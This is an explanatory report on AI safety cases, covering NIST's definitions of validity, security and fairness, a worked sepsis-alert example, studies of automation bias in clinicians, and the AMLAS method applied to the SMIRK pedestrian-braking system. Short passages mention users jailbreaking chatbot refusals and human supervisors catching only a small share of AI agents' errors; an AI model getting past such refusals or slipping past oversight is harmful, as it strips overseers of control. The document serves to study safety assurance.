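# Whether AI Safety Can Be Assured Without Good Results on Validity, Security and Fairness, and How Safety Cases Combine the Evidence

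## What a safety case is, and what validity, security and fairness measure

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. British operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms have had to write them for decades, and engineers now write them for driverless vehicles, medical software and other systems that rely on artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the evidence in an AI safety case measures something other than safety, namely how often the system is wrong (validity), whether it withstands attack (security), and whether it fails some groups of people more often than others (fairness). It helps to define "safe" and specify what each of these measurements counts before asking how much they prove.

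### Being safe and showing it

Engineers call a system safe when its residual risk, the risk that remains after all the safety measures, is acceptable for a stated use. This is a weaker standard than in everyday speech, where "safe" suggests no danger at all. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, a paper on the regulation of dangerous industries, observed that a society could probably reach absolute safety only by giving up hazardous activities altogether. British regulators make "acceptable" more specific by requiring operators to bring risks "as low as reasonably practicable". The word "reasonably" allows operators to consider cost, but the greater the risk, the more money they must be ready to spend on reducing it. Safety also depends on the stated use. A program that warns nurses about deteriorating adults could be dangerous on a children's ward, because a healthy infant's heart beats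 much faster than an adult's.

Whether a system is safe is a separate question from whether anyone has shown that it is. Wilkinson had seen well-managed installations with poor safety cases, and poor installations whose cases suggested better conditions than inspectors would find. A regulator deciding on a licence mostly sees the safety case, which is why so much effort goes into its quality. Preparing the case can also lead to changes in the system. Wilkinson describes an oil platform whose operator, while preparing its case, noticed long stretches of pressure-relief pipework with no emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing the problem.

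Most writers cite the definition of a safety case from a UK defence standard, Def Stan 00-056. The Ministry of Defence's online guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), defines it as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe "for a given application ...". *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites the same standard but has "acceptably safe" instead of "safe". The difference matters little, because the ministry lists among the purposes of a safety case providing evidence that all identified risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The ministry also distinguishes the safety case, which starts with the first concept and keeps developing while the system is in service, from the safety case report, which summarises the arguments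 and evidence at some stage of a project.

### From a reactor fire to other industries

In 1957, a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire. The accident led to the UK's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to NEI Magazine's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Accounts differ slightly on when safety cases began. According to Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, the nuclear industry used them for reactor design from the 1950s and the law required them from 1965. Habli and colleagues date their first adoption to 1965.

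Elsewhere, the idea came from a government inquiry into health and safety at work. In 1972 its chairman, Lord Robens, recommended that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. Wilkinson illustrates the difference between prescribing methods and setting goals with two British rules of the 1960s. One forbade anyone to use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The other required factories to fence dangerous machinery securely, without specifying which parts or how. When a rule only sets a goal, somebody still has to show that the chosen method is good enough, and a safety case is a way to do that.

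Disasters led other industries to adopt safety cases. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and two years later a plant at Seveso in Italy released a large quantity of dioxin. A European directive then required manufacturers to write safety reports. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 men. Lord Cullen's inquiry endorsed safety cases, and regulations in 1992 carried out some of its main recommendations, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Habli and colleagues add the railways, after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988, and most recently high-rise housing, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. They concede that industries have adopted safety cases because the method looks sensible, without conclusive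 evidence that it works. Safety cases still appeal for AI because a regulator who prescribes methods for a fast-changing technology risks prescribing obsolete ones.

### Claim, argument, evidence

A safety case has three parts. The claim is what its writer asserts, the evidence is the test results and analyses, and the argument explains why that evidence is enough. An invented hospital system that alerts nurses to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how they fit together:

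1. Claim: the alert system is acceptably safe for use on the adult wards of this hospital.
2. Hazard: a patient develops sepsis and the system raises no alert.
3. Lower-level claim: the system misses no more than 20 of every 100 patients with sepsis.
4. Evidence: in a trial on 1,000 patients from these wards, 100 had sepsis and the system missed 15 of them.
5. Argument: future patients will resemble those in the trial, and nurses will go on making their usual rounds, so a missed alert leaves a patient no worse off than before the hospital installed the system.

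The fifth line is the one to worry about. Nurses who come to trust the alerts may look less carefully at patients without one, and then a missed alert does leave those patients worse off. The trial result would still be true and the claim at the top could be false. A bare list of test results would have hidden the problem. (*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, a study of a real program that recommends sepsis treatment, also works from hazards: it starts with four, based on clinicians' opinion and existing research, and goes on to identify unsafe scenarios.)

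The argument was the last part of the safety case to be added. Early nuclear safety cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. Rushby recounts that in the late 1970s Britain was considering an American type of reactor that relied more on computers, including for emergency shutdown, and the engineers had no good way to fit computers into the narrative. They solved this by requiring an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals. Many technical standards still don't include one. Rushby's main example is the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which list 71 objectives for the most critical programs. The committee that wrote the list presumably had reasons for it, but the reader has to reconstruct them.

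Even a good argument falls short of proof, because nobody can test every path through a program of moderate size or know everything about the environment in which it will run. Rushby therefore classes these arguments as inductive, meaning that the premises can strongly support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. There is no generally accepted way to grade the strength of that support, so much depends on the reviewer's judgement.

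### Counting errors

The trial in the example yields more than one number. Suppose its full results were these:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Patients without sepsis | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 175 | 825 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the system catches, 85 / 100 = 85%. The false negative rate is the share it misses, 15 / 100 = 15%, so the two always add up to 100%. The false positive rate is the share of patients without sepsis who set off an alert, 90 / 900 = 10%.

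Each rate has its own denominator, so a low false positive rate can be misleading. Here the rate is 10%, but slightly more than half of the alerts (90 of 175) are false, because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it nine to one. Overall accuracy is even more misleading. The system is right about 895 patients in 1,000, or 89.5%, but a system that never raised an alert would be right about 900 and miss every patient with sepsis.

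Programs of this kind usually compute a risk score and raise an alert above some threshold. If the hospital lowers the threshold, the system misses fewer patients but raises more false alarms. Either error can be a hazard. Habli and colleagues use the example of a satellite system that detects wildfires. A missed fire delays the response, while a false alert sends crews to the wrong place and leaves fewer for real fires. Their safety requirements limit both errors. The system must identify at least 95% of the active wildfires that the satellite's instrument captures in the area of interest, which means a false negative rate of at most 5%. It may raise no more false alerts than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. The limit on false alerts is a monthly count rather than a rate, presumably because there is no obvious number of "non-fires" to divide by.

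### What the other properties mean

The remaining definitions below come from *AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, a chapter of the *AI Risk Management Framework*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released this voluntary guide in January 2023 and is now revising it. The chapter borrows several of its definitions from international standards. NIST names false positive and false negative rates as measures of accuracy. The other metrics here are common choices, and NIST leaves both the choice of metric and the pass mark to human judgement.

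NIST lists validity first and treats it as the base for the rest. Validating a system means confirming, with objective evidence, that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. Sensitivity is a typical metric for the sepsis alert, provided the test patients are representative of those on the wards. A test is also called valid if it measures what people take it to measure. If the hospital had identified its 100 sepsis patients from billing codes, the trial would partly have measured how well the program predicts billing codes.

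Reliability and robustness are easy to confuse with validity. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Engineers often express it as failures per thousand hours of operation. An alert program that crashes every other night is unreliable, even if its sensitivity is excellent. Robustness is the ability to maintain the same level of performance in a variety of circumstances. One could measure it as the drop in sensitivity when the program moves to another hospital. NIST adds that a robust system should behave in ways that minimise harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting.

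Security is a system's ability to withstand people who try to make it fail or steal from it. NIST defines a secure system as one that maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. The attacks it names include adversarial examples (inputs altered by an attacker to cause an error), the poisoning of training data, and the theft of models or data. A typical metric is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that work.

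Fairness is the least settled of these terms. NIST connects it with equality, equity, harmful bias and discrimination, and warns that ideas of fairness differ between cultures and applications. For safety purposes, the useful part of this idea is the absence of unjustified differences in error or harm between groups of people. A typical metric is the gap between two groups' false negative rates. NIST's notion also includes problems that comparing error rates would not reveal. For example, a program whose predictions are balanced across groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities.

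NIST calls a system safe if it does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. This definition concerns what happens in the world, whereas the metrics above mostly count what the system does. For example, a missed alert adds the same amount to the false negative rate whether the patient recovers or dies. NIST recognises this and asks that measurements account for the greater harm that some failures cause.

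### The model and the system around it

An AI model is the trained component that turns an input into an output, such as a patient's blood pressure and temperature into a risk score. The system is everything that has to work together for the output to do good or harm. Habli and colleagues describe AI systems as combinations of models, conventional software, hardware and human operators, and insist that a safety case must cover the whole system.

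The rest of a system can make up for a weak model. In one example, an AI component stabilises a drone in flight, and a separate monitor limits the component's outputs so that no sudden, large change of direction reaches the propellers. This makes the drone safer than its AI component alone. But a monitor needs something to check outputs against, and an image-recognition program usually has no correct answer available while it is running.

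Harm can also come from how a tool fits its setting, even when the model works well. Intensive care units may require a written prescription before a nurse gives a drug, but in an emergency a doctor may tell the nurse to give it immediately, and the doctor writes the prescription afterwards. Suppose a hospital installs an AI tool that works only once the prescription is in the electronic record. The tool could delay urgent treatment even if all its outputs were correct.

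General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, complicate this because their developers don't build them for one final system. Habli and colleagues note that safety cases for such models have mostly assessed whether the model has dangerous capabilities, apart from any particular deployment. They argue that such a model cannot cause harm on its own. For example, a model with knowledge of pathogens becomes dangerous when someone with bad intentions and laboratory resources can use it. This holds for a model that only answers questions, but once a developer connects the model to tools that let it act, the model and tools form a system in Habli and colleagues' sense, and the safety case has to cover both.

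The sepsis alert shows how much the two levels can differ. The model catches 85 of the 100 patients with sepsis. If nurses are busy or tired of false alarms and respond in time to only 80% of the correct alerts, 68 patients get prompt treatment because of the system. Routine rounds may find some of the other 32, but how many depends on staffing and habits that no test of the model would measure.

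## Whether safety requires good results on the other characteristics

A mediocre score for the sepsis model doesn't settle whether the ward is safe, because nurses on their rounds may find some of the patients the alert misses. On a quick reading, NIST's 2023 framework seems to imply instead that no system can be safe with a poor score for accuracy, security or fairness. It calls validity and reliability a necessary condition of trustworthiness, and adds that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics".

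The text supports less than that, because both statements are about trustworthiness, which in NIST's scheme covers privacy, transparency and other things besides safety. A program that leaks its users' shopping habits may be untrustworthy without putting anyone in danger. NIST also says in the same chapter that the characteristics rarely all apply in every setting, and that some matter more than others in a given situation. The wording may change too. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department was preparing "targeted modifications" early this year, and that nine trade associations asked it to keep the framework's core structure. NIST describes the revision as still in progress, so the test should use the 2023 text.

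### Causes, proof and definition

Safety can depend on another property causally, evidentially or by definition. Distinguishing these kinds of dependence helps because a counterexample to one often doesn't refute the others.

The causal kind is the most familiar. A program misses a tumour, nobody else looks at the scan, and the patient starts treatment months late. Security can matter in the same way. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe how an attacker can compromise part of a system, which then behaves abnormally and hurts someone. They conclude that security is often a precondition of safety. They say "often" because a compromised system doesn't always do damage.

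Evidential dependence concerns the proof that a system is safe. Suppose a developer accidentally tests a tumour detector on the same scans it learned from. The detector may be excellent, but the test can't show it, because the program could have memorised the answers. Or suppose the test was sound, but an intruder altered the program a week later. The results now describe software the hospital no longer runs. Patients may come to no harm either way, but the test results don't support the safety case. NIST similarly notes that a transparent system isn't necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is.

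Fairness can also be linked to safety by definition. Habli and colleagues place their safety argument under an ethical claim that a system's benefits, tolerable residual risk and limits on people's autonomy are equitably distributed among everyone affected. This rules out arrangements in which some groups bear risk but get no benefit. Suppose that all 15 patients missed by the sepsis alert were pregnant women. On this view, the hospital couldn't defend the risk by pointing to the 85% the alert caught overall, because concentrating the danger on one group would itself make the risk unacceptable. The argument assumes that whether a risk is acceptable depends on who bears it as well as how large it is. Writers who treat fairness and safety as separate values to be balanced would reject that assumption. The argument also covers only unfairness in who is harmed, so it doesn't apply to a program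 that unfairly shows well-paid jobs mostly to men, which few safety engineers would call unsafe.

### Safe systems with poor scores

A factory robot with a bad vision model can still be safe if it works inside a cage and a switch on the door, called an interlock, cuts its power whenever the door opens. The model could fail to recognise half the people in view without anyone being injured, because nobody is within reach while the arm is moving. Its false negative rate therefore has almost no bearing on safety. Habli and colleagues make a milder version of this point about their drone. They say the monitor that limits the AI component's outputs may also reduce what the developer has to prove about that component.

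All this assumes that the interlock works. Someone has to show that the switch still works after 100,000 openings, that the arm stops before a person can reach it, and that workers in a hurry don't tape the switch down. These are questions about the switch's reliability, validity and something close to security. They are much easier to answer for a switch than for a neural network, which is a good reason to use an interlock. But some machines have no safe state to fall back on. A drone, for example, falls if it stops its propellers. For aircraft, Habli and colleagues describe designs that hand control to a conventional, less adaptive program when the AI's performance drops below a threshold. The fallback program and the threshold also need evidence.

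An advisory tool whose output somebody always checks is only partly similar, because the barrier is a person, who can be tired or rushed and whom the tool can influence. A bad program could therefore do more than waste a radiologist's time, even if the radiologist reads every scan in full before looking at the program's opinion. Habli and colleagues note that human oversight also weakens in organisations whose staff don't feel safe disagreeing with the AI.

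Other systems are safe because they do very little. The sepsis program that never raises an alert misses every patient with sepsis, so it would fail any validation against its intended use. Yet on a ward where the nurses carried on exactly as before, it would leave nobody worse off. It is invalid but safe, in the limited sense that it does no harm as long as nobody relies on it. Once nurses take its silence as a sign of health, the same program is dangerous. Doing nothing can also be harmful in itself. A driverless car that halts whenever it is unsure may be fine in a car park but lethal in the fast lane of a motorway.

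Poor security can be harmless too, at least for a time. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but users have found ways around these refusals, called jailbreaks. Critics of jailbreak research objected that the resulting bomb-making instructions were too naive to be useful in practice. Qi and colleagues accepted that the immediate danger was moderate, but still counted a broken guardrail as a security failure. They also expected the hazards to grow as models became more powerful. A safety case that relies on a model lacking dangerous knowledge therefore has to be rewritten when the model gains that knowledge.

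### Leveson on reliability and safety

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues more generally against inferring a system's safety from the quality of its parts. She treats reliability and safety as different properties, neither of which guarantees the other. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires. Safety, the absence of accidents, is a property of the whole system because accidents also arise from how the parts interact with each other and with their surroundings. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a workbench but cannot determine whether the plant is safe by studying the valve alone.

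One of Leveson's examples is a chemical reactor controlled by a computer. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. The computer had just added catalyst to the reactor and was beginning to increase the flow of cooling water when a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. It sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were, so the flow stayed low, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere. This happened even though the computer had followed its specification exactly. Conversely, operators sometimes make a plant safer by departing from a written procedure that would cause an accident, even though they are unreliable by the standard of that procedure.

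The argument is convincing about reliability, but it is less clear that it works against validity. A defender of NIST's position could reply that the reactor's program was reliable but never valid, since the rule "leave everything as it was" didn't suit a reactor in the middle of a reaction. The reply depends largely on what "requirements" means in the definition of validation. The program met its written specification, so if that is what the word means, Leveson's objection holds. If it means what the plant needed, the program was not valid, and the accident supports the view that validity is necessary for safety. But on that broader reading, validating a component requires knowing how it behaves in the rest of the plant, which is most of what Leveson was asking for.

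Good security isn't enough to make a system safe either. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* points out that a technically secure system can still cause harm through wrong outputs or unsafe decisions.

### What gets past the check

A program's safety can depend heavily on the rest of the system. Suppose two hospitals use the same program to screen for a disease, and it misses 5% of the people who have it, or 50 out of every 1,000. Clinicians then see every patient. In the first hospital, they work as carefully as they would without the program and catch 90% of those 50, so 5 of the 1,000 (0.5%) go undiagnosed. In the second, they have come to rely on the program and catch only 40%, so 30 (3%) go undiagnosed. People with the disease are six times as likely to go undiagnosed in the second hospital, even though the program misses the same share of cases in both.

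If the program misses a share *m* of cases and the clinicians catch a share *c* of those misses, the share of cases that both miss is *m* × (1 − *c*). A hospital that can tolerate a final miss rate of *t* can therefore require that *m* be no more than *t* / (1 − *c*). The last column below uses *t* = 0.5%.

| Share of the program's misses that clinicians catch | Final miss rate if the program misses 5% | Highest program miss rate that keeps the final rate at 0.5% |
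|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 67% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 3% | 0.8% |
| 0% | 5% | 0.5% |

The two rates may not be independent, however, because a better program gives clinicians more reason to relax their checks. If the developer cut the program's misses from 5% to 2%, but the clinicians' catch rate fell from 90% to 40% as a result, the final miss rate would rise from 0.5% to 1.2%.

The value of *c* is also easy to get wrong. A clinician who finds 90% of all cases when working alone won't necessarily find 90% of the cases that the program missed, since a faint tumour is hard for both to see. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) provides some evidence of this overlap. In the trial, thirteen family doctors in Spain handled 260 difficult consultations with simulated patients, some with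 an AI assistant and some without. In the consultations without it, the assistant still ran in the background, but the doctors didn't see its suggestions. When its leading suggestion was wrong, 38.8% of the doctors' own first diagnoses matched it.

The formula also leaves out cases where clinicians overrule the program when it is right. If they wrongly dismiss a share *d* of the cases the program found, the final miss rate becomes *m* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*) × *d*. If the careful clinicians dismiss just 1% of the correct findings, this adds about 9.5 missed patients to the original 5, and the final rate nearly triples to 1.45%.

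### How well people catch AI errors

A breast-screening experiment by Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), reported in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, provides all three quantities. Five radiologists and a commercial AI program acted as first readers of mammograms from 220 women, and four other radiologists then checked each case with the first reader's marks visible. (One of the researchers works for the program's manufacturer.) Cancer was present in 368 of the readings, and the first readers, human and AI together, missed it in 52. The second readers found 20 of these, a catch rate of 38%, but they also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had marked correctly. The second reading therefore reduced the miss rate only from 14.1% to 12.2%.

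The radiologists weren't especially deferential to the AI. Their odds of correcting a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a colleague, and they made more corrections when told the source. But Sossavi and colleagues found that this extra scrutiny mostly removed false alarms. That makes sense, because radiologists can question a box drawn on the image, but a missed cancer has no box to prompt a second look.

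Catch rates elsewhere vary widely. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, a study of 3,902 examinations for bleeding in the skull, identified 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed and at least one AI program had flagged. A second radiologist found 16 of them, or 67%. The true figure could be lower, because nobody re-examined the scans that both radiologists and all the programs had called normal. The missed bleeds were also a human's errors, so the study measures the benefit of a second reader and doesn't test deference to AI. People do better with text. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a cut of 88%. Omissions may be especially hard to spot, according to the same paper. In *Large Language Model Assistant for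 Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of six doctors deleted the false entry, and the one who left it in was the least experienced.

These numbers don't separate checkers who missed something on their own from checkers whom the AI misled. Psychologists call being misled in this way automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms, overlooking a problem that the system didn't flag and acting on wrong advice, and says the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and people's accountability for the result. The first form is more relevant to a program that misses diseases, but experiments often test only the second. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members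 of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and cadets at the US military academy did so in 3.9%, but the design couldn't detect when participants failed to notice something the AI had left out.

Doctors have done much worse than that in some experiments. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. These figures probably overstate the danger in a real clinic, because the researchers first showed ten correct suggestions to build trust and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, a far higher error rate than a hospital should accept. Even so, assuming a catch rate of 40% no longer looks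 pessimistic.

Smaller studies suggest how it happens. *Diagnostic performance of bpMRI versus mpMRI and AI-assisted bpMRI* describes a reader of prostate scans who gave a subtle lesion an intermediate score, then lowered it after the AI failed to detect the lesion. A biopsy found cancer. This is the *d* of the formula in reverse, because the clinician dropped a correct finding after seeing the program's result. Experience seems to protect people, though not evenly. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports what happened when AI wrongly marked aneurysms (weak, bulging spots in an artery) on brain scans. The number of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30, while the number for very experienced readers stayed at 19. With only 30 readings in each group, this is weak evidence that experts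 are immune.

Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Those whose version contained deliberate errors did significantly worse. Explanations don't reliably solve the problem either. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and people defer more when an answer is hard to verify.

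Warnings about specific answers look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training each judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three of them. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. A hospital that adopted the traffic light would add another AI system to its barrier, and would need to know how often the light is green when the advice is wrong.

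AI advice may still do more good than harm. The assistant tested by Cusacovich and colleagues raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the right diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%, though one of the researchers has a tie to its maker. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it agreed with it 55.8% of the time, while doctors who could not see it agreed by coincidence 38.8% of the time. The gap is large enough to worry about, but the study was too small to rule out chance. A tool can help most patients while weakening the check that would have protected the others.

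Supervising AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, may be harder than checking one answer at a time. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports that in three experiments that a team of agents helped to run, the human supervisor detected only 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' errors. Other agents caught some of the errors that the supervisor missed. A system's accuracy also doesn't show how much checking it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%, presumably because the second system's mistakes were easier to pick out. Supervisors also need time to act. Participants in the NIST workshop that MeriTalk covered warned that agents may fail faster than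 people can respond, in which case even an alert supervisor would catch none of the failures in time.

Whether safety requires good results on the other characteristics, and how good they must be, depends on what else stands between an error and harm. Whoever relies on that barrier has to provide evidence for it as well. For the sepsis alert, the evidence would come from a trial with the program switched on and the usual number of nurses on duty, including at night. The trial would count how many patients the program missed but the nurses found in time, and how many correct alerts the nurses dismissed. A hospital that skips the trial and uses a figure of 90% in its safety case is assuming slightly more than the best result described here, which came from people correcting text.

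## How a hazard becomes a required score: a pedestrian-braking example

A hospital can work backwards from the share of patients it can accept missing to the share its program may miss. Makers of a car that brakes for pedestrians must do the same in more steps, because the program judges single camera images, while a dangerous encounter lasts several seconds. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), sets out a method for deriving requirements on one machine-learning component from a hazard of the whole system, and for building the component's safety case in the process.

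One unusually open trial of the method used SMIRK, a Swedish research system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) published the complete safety case for the system's pedestrian-recognition component, along with the code and images, so outsiders can check the argument and the calculations.

### The six stages

AMLAS runs alongside the development of the component:

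1. Scoping: safety engineers take a hazard of the whole vehicle and decide how much of the job of controlling it falls to the component. The requirement doesn't mention machine learning yet.
2. Requirements: they translate it into quantities they can measure on a model. Some concern performance (how often the model is right) and others robustness, for instance to changes in the light or in a person's posture.
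3. Data: they specify what the training and test data must contain.
4. Learning: developers train candidate models, record their choices and select one.
5. Verification: people who didn't build the model test it on data the developers never used.
6. Deployment: engineers install the model, test the whole system and plan how to monitor it.

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. Hawkins and colleagues expect experts or regulators to supply the tolerable level of risk, which the method itself does not provide. The component's safety case also assumes that the requirements it inherits are correct.

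*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) shows how to turn a safety requirement into numerical targets. It starts from the requirement that a driverless car must stop if a pedestrian is crossing. The car's camera program must therefore recognise people on or near the crossing by the time the car is 50 metres away, which the paper gives as the comfortable stopping distance at 60 km/h. The program may miss a person in no more than one image in five, because the next component ignores changes that last a single image. It must also place each person within 50 cm of their true position, a margin the researchers judged sufficient.

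Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking slows the car by about 20 km/h every second, so it needs three seconds to stop from 60 km/h. At an average speed of 30 km/h, it would travel 25 metres in that time. A car that didn't slow down would travel 50 metres. The extra 25 metres errs on the side of safety and may be meant to allow for the time it takes to decide, although the paper doesn't say so.

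### SMIRK's hazards and limits

SMIRK assists a human driver and controls only the brakes. It operates in very easy driving conditions, on a single-lane country road on a clear day, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. A radar detects objects ahead. When the car is less than four seconds from hitting one, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly filter, then checks whether the object resembles the training images. If it does, and the result passes a few common-sense rules, such as that a pedestrian must be on the ground, the car brakes at full power.

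The team identified two hazards in a workshop. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for nothing, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe of the two but noted that the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. The main limits on the recognition component are these:

- It must recognise pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
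- It must miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It must produce no more than one false positive per 1,000 images (0.1%) within 80 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it must not miss a pedestrian within 80 metres more than once.

The 80 metres probably comes from the four-second rule, since a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in that time. The team also required the component to recognise upright people of any size or appearance, so the safety case does not cover somebody lying in the road.

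Per image, the limit on false positives is 70 times stricter than the limit on misses. That is reasonable if drivers brake when SMIRK doesn't, but the safety case contains no estimate of how often they would. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a human backup may suffer from automation bias, and they want the requirements to account for it.

### What the data must contain

A model learns its task from examples, so the data partly replace a written specification. Hawkins and colleagues want data to have four properties:

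- Relevant data match the place of use. A program that reads X-rays in British hospitals needs images from the types of machine those hospitals own.
- Complete data cover the whole range of operating conditions, such as every time of day for a car that drives around the clock.
- Accurate data have correct labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which one model's errors fell by 30% after three eye specialists settled disputed labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote.
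- Balanced data contain enough examples of each class and each relevant group. In the data for a DeepMind model that detects acute kidney failure, 93.6% of the patients were male.

A simulator makes relevance and accuracy easy to achieve, because it generates the scenes the team asks for and labels every pixel. Completeness and balance depend on its catalogue of human figures. SMIRK's has eight: three women and three men in casual or business clothes, a male construction worker and a boy. The team ran each figure through the same 616 scenarios, so half the data show men, 37.5% women and 12.5% a child. Among pedestrians killed in Sweden, 57% are men, 31% are women and 12% are under 20. The team aimed for roughly those shares but raised the share of women to reduce a possible gender bias.

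These percentages describe the full dataset. The team trained the model on only three of the figures, two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and reserved the boy, the construction worker and a businesswoman for the final test. This made the test more demanding and a better guide to how the model performs on pedestrians it hasn't seen. But SMIRK could therefore meet the requirement to include every type of pedestrian even though its training data contained no children or construction workers.

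### The test results

Engineers from a company that had not helped build the model ran the final test on 208,884 images. The table shows the results for the detector alone and with the anomaly filter.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
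| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The recognition figures are slightly too low, because Borg and colleagues divided by all images, including those with nobody in them. With the filter on, the component recognised about 98% of the pedestrians within 80 metres.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but for the five-image sequences they apply a limit of 3% when reporting the results. The written requirement, 99% of sequences, allows only 1%. By that standard, neither version passes. The detector alone produces too many false positives, and adding the filter to remove them causes too many repeated misses. (About half of the detector's false positives were badly placed boxes around the boy, for whom braking would be right. Most of the others were pyramids, which the simulator uses as obstacles.)

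The repeated misses also show that errors come in runs. With the filter, the component missed about 2% of pedestrian images within 80 metres. If misses were independent, about 0.4% of sequences would contain two or more, but the real share was six times that. Tolerating isolated misses protects a system less when one miss makes the next more likely.

The results by type of pedestrian, at all distances up to about 100 metres, show where the filter went wrong:

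| Figure | Images | Missed by detector alone | Missed with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 67,569 | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Construction worker | 67,609 | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Boy | 67,534 | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |

The component's overall figures are worst for the boy, but nearly all of its misses occurred when he was more than 80 metres away, outside SMIRK's range, where a child occupies only a few pixels. Borg and colleagues checked the results for the boy separately and found that the component met the limits, missing him 0.81% of the time within 50 metres.

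The result for the construction worker is more troubling. The filter raised the number of times the component missed him from 54 to 2,600, presumably because his clothes looked unlike anything in the training images. All of the filter's additional misses were within 50 metres. Since every figure went through the same scenarios, he should account for about a third of the 87,000 pedestrian images at that range, or 29,000. The component therefore missed him roughly 9% of the time at a distance where the limit is 7%. The average for all three figures is still within the limit, at 3.2%, because the component missed the other two much less often. A wrong rejection can also be final, because once the filter rejects an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter.

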